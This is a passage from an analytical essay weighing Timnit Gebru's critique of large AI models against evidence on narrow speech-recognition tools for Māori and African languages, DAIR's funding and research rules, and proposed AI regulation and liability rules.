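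Whisper can add sentences that nobody said because it produces its transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, and can continue with plausible text when the speaker pauses. Many other speech programs use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which divides a recording into slices lasting a fraction of a second and assigns each slice a letter or a blank. Merging the repeats and dropping the blanks turns "kk–i–aa" into "kia". These programs make mistakes, but they are unlikely to add a sentence. This difference supports Gebru's preference for a tightly defined output, but not her view that the problem comes from using one giant model, since Meta has CTC models that cover more than 1,600 languages.

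Gebru's favourite alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori in ten days. By comparison, OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Nine of the eleven people on Te Hiku's data science project are Indigenous, and the organisation decides who may use the recordings. Gebru says Te Hiku turned down an American company because "everything we do has to serve the Māori people first".

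Te Hiku claims 92 per cent accuracy for its tools, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024). Researchers usually report the opposite figure:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If Te Hiku's figure refers to words, about 8 in 100 are wrong. ElevenLabs, an American company, claims in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* that its general product has an error rate of 3.1 per cent on a public test in which people read sentences aloud. Neither figure has been independently checked, and they come from different recordings. Te Hiku's control over its data also makes an outside comparison harder, though its members may be happy to accept that.

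*BuzzASR* (2026) is a fairer test of single-language models in general, covering more than 100 of them, all from the same family as Whisper. The table compares the best of them for five languages with Whisper itself and Meta's best multilingual model. Lower error scores are better.

| Language | Single-language model | Whisper | Meta's best multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | 1.31 | 5.82 | 2.63 |
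| Lithuanian | 2.11 | 6.69 | 3.81 |
| Māori | 10.06 | 17.20 | 7.82 |
| Luganda | 24.97 | 43.65 | 6.87 |
| Luo | 76.92 | 34.34 | 7.32 |

Single-language models did better in Macedonian and Lithuanian, but Meta's multilingual models were far ahead in Luganda and Luo, which people speak in Uganda and Kenya. This is probably because a multilingual model can reuse what it has learned from related languages when recordings are scarce. If so, single-language models are weakest for the communities the critics most want to help.

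Companies that concentrate on one region can still do well. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five models on spontaneous speech in 14 African languages. Sahara-v2, which specialises in the region, got 23.8 per cent of words wrong on average, compared with 32.1 per cent for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash and 32.2 per cent for the largest Meta model in the test. Sahara was best in nine languages, Gemini in three and Meta's model in two. But the authors work for the company that makes Sahara. To remove faulty recordings, they listened to those on which "our best-performing model" made unusually many mistakes, and discarded about a tenth of the recordings from two of their three sources. If that model was Sahara, the test probably lost some speech that Sahara transcribes badly.

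Small models run much faster. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) compared 52 publicly available models in 39 African languages on the same Nvidia chip. The most accurate, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, typically got 9 per cent of characters wrong and needed about eight minutes to transcribe an hour of speech. Meta's smallest CTC model, with 300 million parameters, got 16 per cent wrong but took under six seconds. A radio station searching its archive might choose the small model, but a court would want the large one. In *Scaling HuBERT for African Languages*, Caubrière and Gauthier (2025) trained models of three sizes only on African speech and report that the larger ones also performed significantly better.

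These results show that the qualities Gebru tends to treat together don't always occur together. Meta's speech models do a single job, as she wants, but they are large and belong to Meta. Te Hiku owns its model but built it with Nvidia's software, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. A group can also adapt a big company's model to its own language, and *WaxalNet* (2026) releases over 100 such models for African languages. This is probably the cheapest way to get good accuracy, but the community then depends on a model whose training it didn't control.

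Tools built for one task can still do harm, as face-matching software and the Dutch model for childcare benefits show. Gebru acknowledges that her own specialty, computer vision, has produced a lot of surveillance. Testers can find out whether a narrow tool works, but someone still has to decide whether a police force should have it. Gebru argues that the people affected should own the tool, which is easier to arrange for language tools than for police software.

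### DAIR's rules and money

DAIR is meant to show that research can work this way. Under its published research philosophy, staff should build trust with a community before studying it, treat its members as experts and pay them, and share what the work produces. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers investigate their own workplaces, follows these rules.

An early project used satellite images to study segregation in South Africa. Official maps class both townships and wealthy suburbs as formal housing, which hides the difference between them. Raesetje Sefala, a computer scientist who grew up in a township, worked with Gebru and others to label 6,768 images from 2006 to 2017, marking wealthy neighbourhoods, poorer ones, non-residential areas and vacant land. They published the dataset in 2021 and noted that others had spent more than $1 million labelling datasets a seventh of the size.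 Researchers can use it to see how neighbourhoods changed after apartheid, the kind of narrow question Gebru thinks AI should answer, but residents will benefit only if a city acts on the results.

DAIR started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. It is building its own computer cluster so that it and similar groups needn't rent machines from Amazon or Google. Gebru says that the cluster costs $400,000 once, and that equivalent cloud services would cost almost $2 million a year. If the machines last four years, and electricity and a technician add $150,000 a year, the cluster costs $250,000 a year. It therefore saves money only if its users would otherwise rent more than about an eighth of that cloud computing. One small institute might not need that much, so it makes sense to share the cluster.

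Gebru wants small language technology groups to cooperate in a similar way. Lesan works on Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP on Ghanaian ones, and both have told her that customers want more languages than either can offer alone. She also says that when Meta announced a model for translating 200 languages, some investors told such groups to close. She proposes a federation whose members would share data and sell through a common interface. Customers could then get more languages in one place, but the federation is still only an idea.

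### What the critics want from governments

The critics' best-known demand is that companies prove their products safe before selling them. In 2023, Gebru pointed out on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that drug makers have to run clinical trials and report side effects, and said the technology industry had nothing comparable. The same year, the AI Now Institute and two partner groups proposed requiring companies to show at every stage that their systems aren't harmful.

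American regulation of medical software is less strict than this comparison suggests. By mid-2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, nearly all because they were similar enough to a device already on sale. But the agency knows what each device is for. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, a strict duty to prove safety would keep every general chatbot off the market. Under a milder rule, regulators could approve a chatbot for some uses, such as drafting letters, but people could still ask it about their chest pains. The duty would also burden a small developer such as a Māori broadcaster more than Google, which can afford more lawyers. Regulators would have to ask for less proof where a mistake does less damage.

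The critics' second demand is liability, which the EU has partly met. A new directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the maker for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so a woman whom a hiring program rejects because of her sex can't claim under it. A second proposal would have made such cases easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

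The critics also want companies to disclose their data and working conditions. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the websites they took most from. The summary needn't say what data workers earned, which Gebru and colleagues had included in their datasheet in 2018. The US standards agency, NIST, proposed its own templates for documenting datasets and models in September 2025, and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) measures how closely the documentation cards on Hugging Face follow them. Disclosures also need to be checked, because developers' claims can be unreliable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a gap between the performance developers claimed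 and what independent users got.

### Who would pay, and what would be lost?

Small institutes can audit large firms when the product is on sale and the question is precise, as Buolamwini and Gebru showed. They can do much less when they need a company's cooperation. Wan and colleagues took a year to score 13 companies and had to gather information on six of them by hand. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, saying the researchers had broken its privacy rules. An institute the size of DAIR can't do much about such a refusal without a legal right of access.

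Money is a harder problem. Te Hiku got about NZ$13 million over seven years from the New Zealand government, which has a legal duty to protect the Māori language. Few of the governments responsible for Africa's languages could spend as much. The Gates Foundation paid for one of the largest collections of African speech that Awobade and colleagues used, and Google paid for another, while Muchai and colleagues work for Microsoft. Money made in technology therefore supports much of the work meant to offer an alternative to technology companies. Gebru expects nothing from industry, because secret data and huge data centres are its competitive advantage. That may be true of chatbots, but Meta has released its speech models for anyone to download, and smaller groups already build on them.

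General systems also do things that a set of specific tools would do badly. Translating directly among 55 African languages, with a separate program for each direction, would take 55 × 54, or 2,970 programs. Translating everything through English would cut the number to 110, which a federation could divide among its members, but each text would be translated twice and pick up errors both times. One large model can handle every pair.

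The greater loss would be the uses nobody plans for. A tenant may want a chatbot to explain a letter from the landlord, draft a reply and put both into Tigrinya for her mother, and no foundation would pay for a tool that does exactly that. Gebru asks why we need chatbots at all. Wan and colleagues cite Microsoft's estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. This suggests that many people have found a reason to use them, though it doesn't show that they are better off. Governments could pay for Māori speech tools and satellite maps while companies went on selling chatbots. Only a strict duty to prove safety before release would force a choice between the two.
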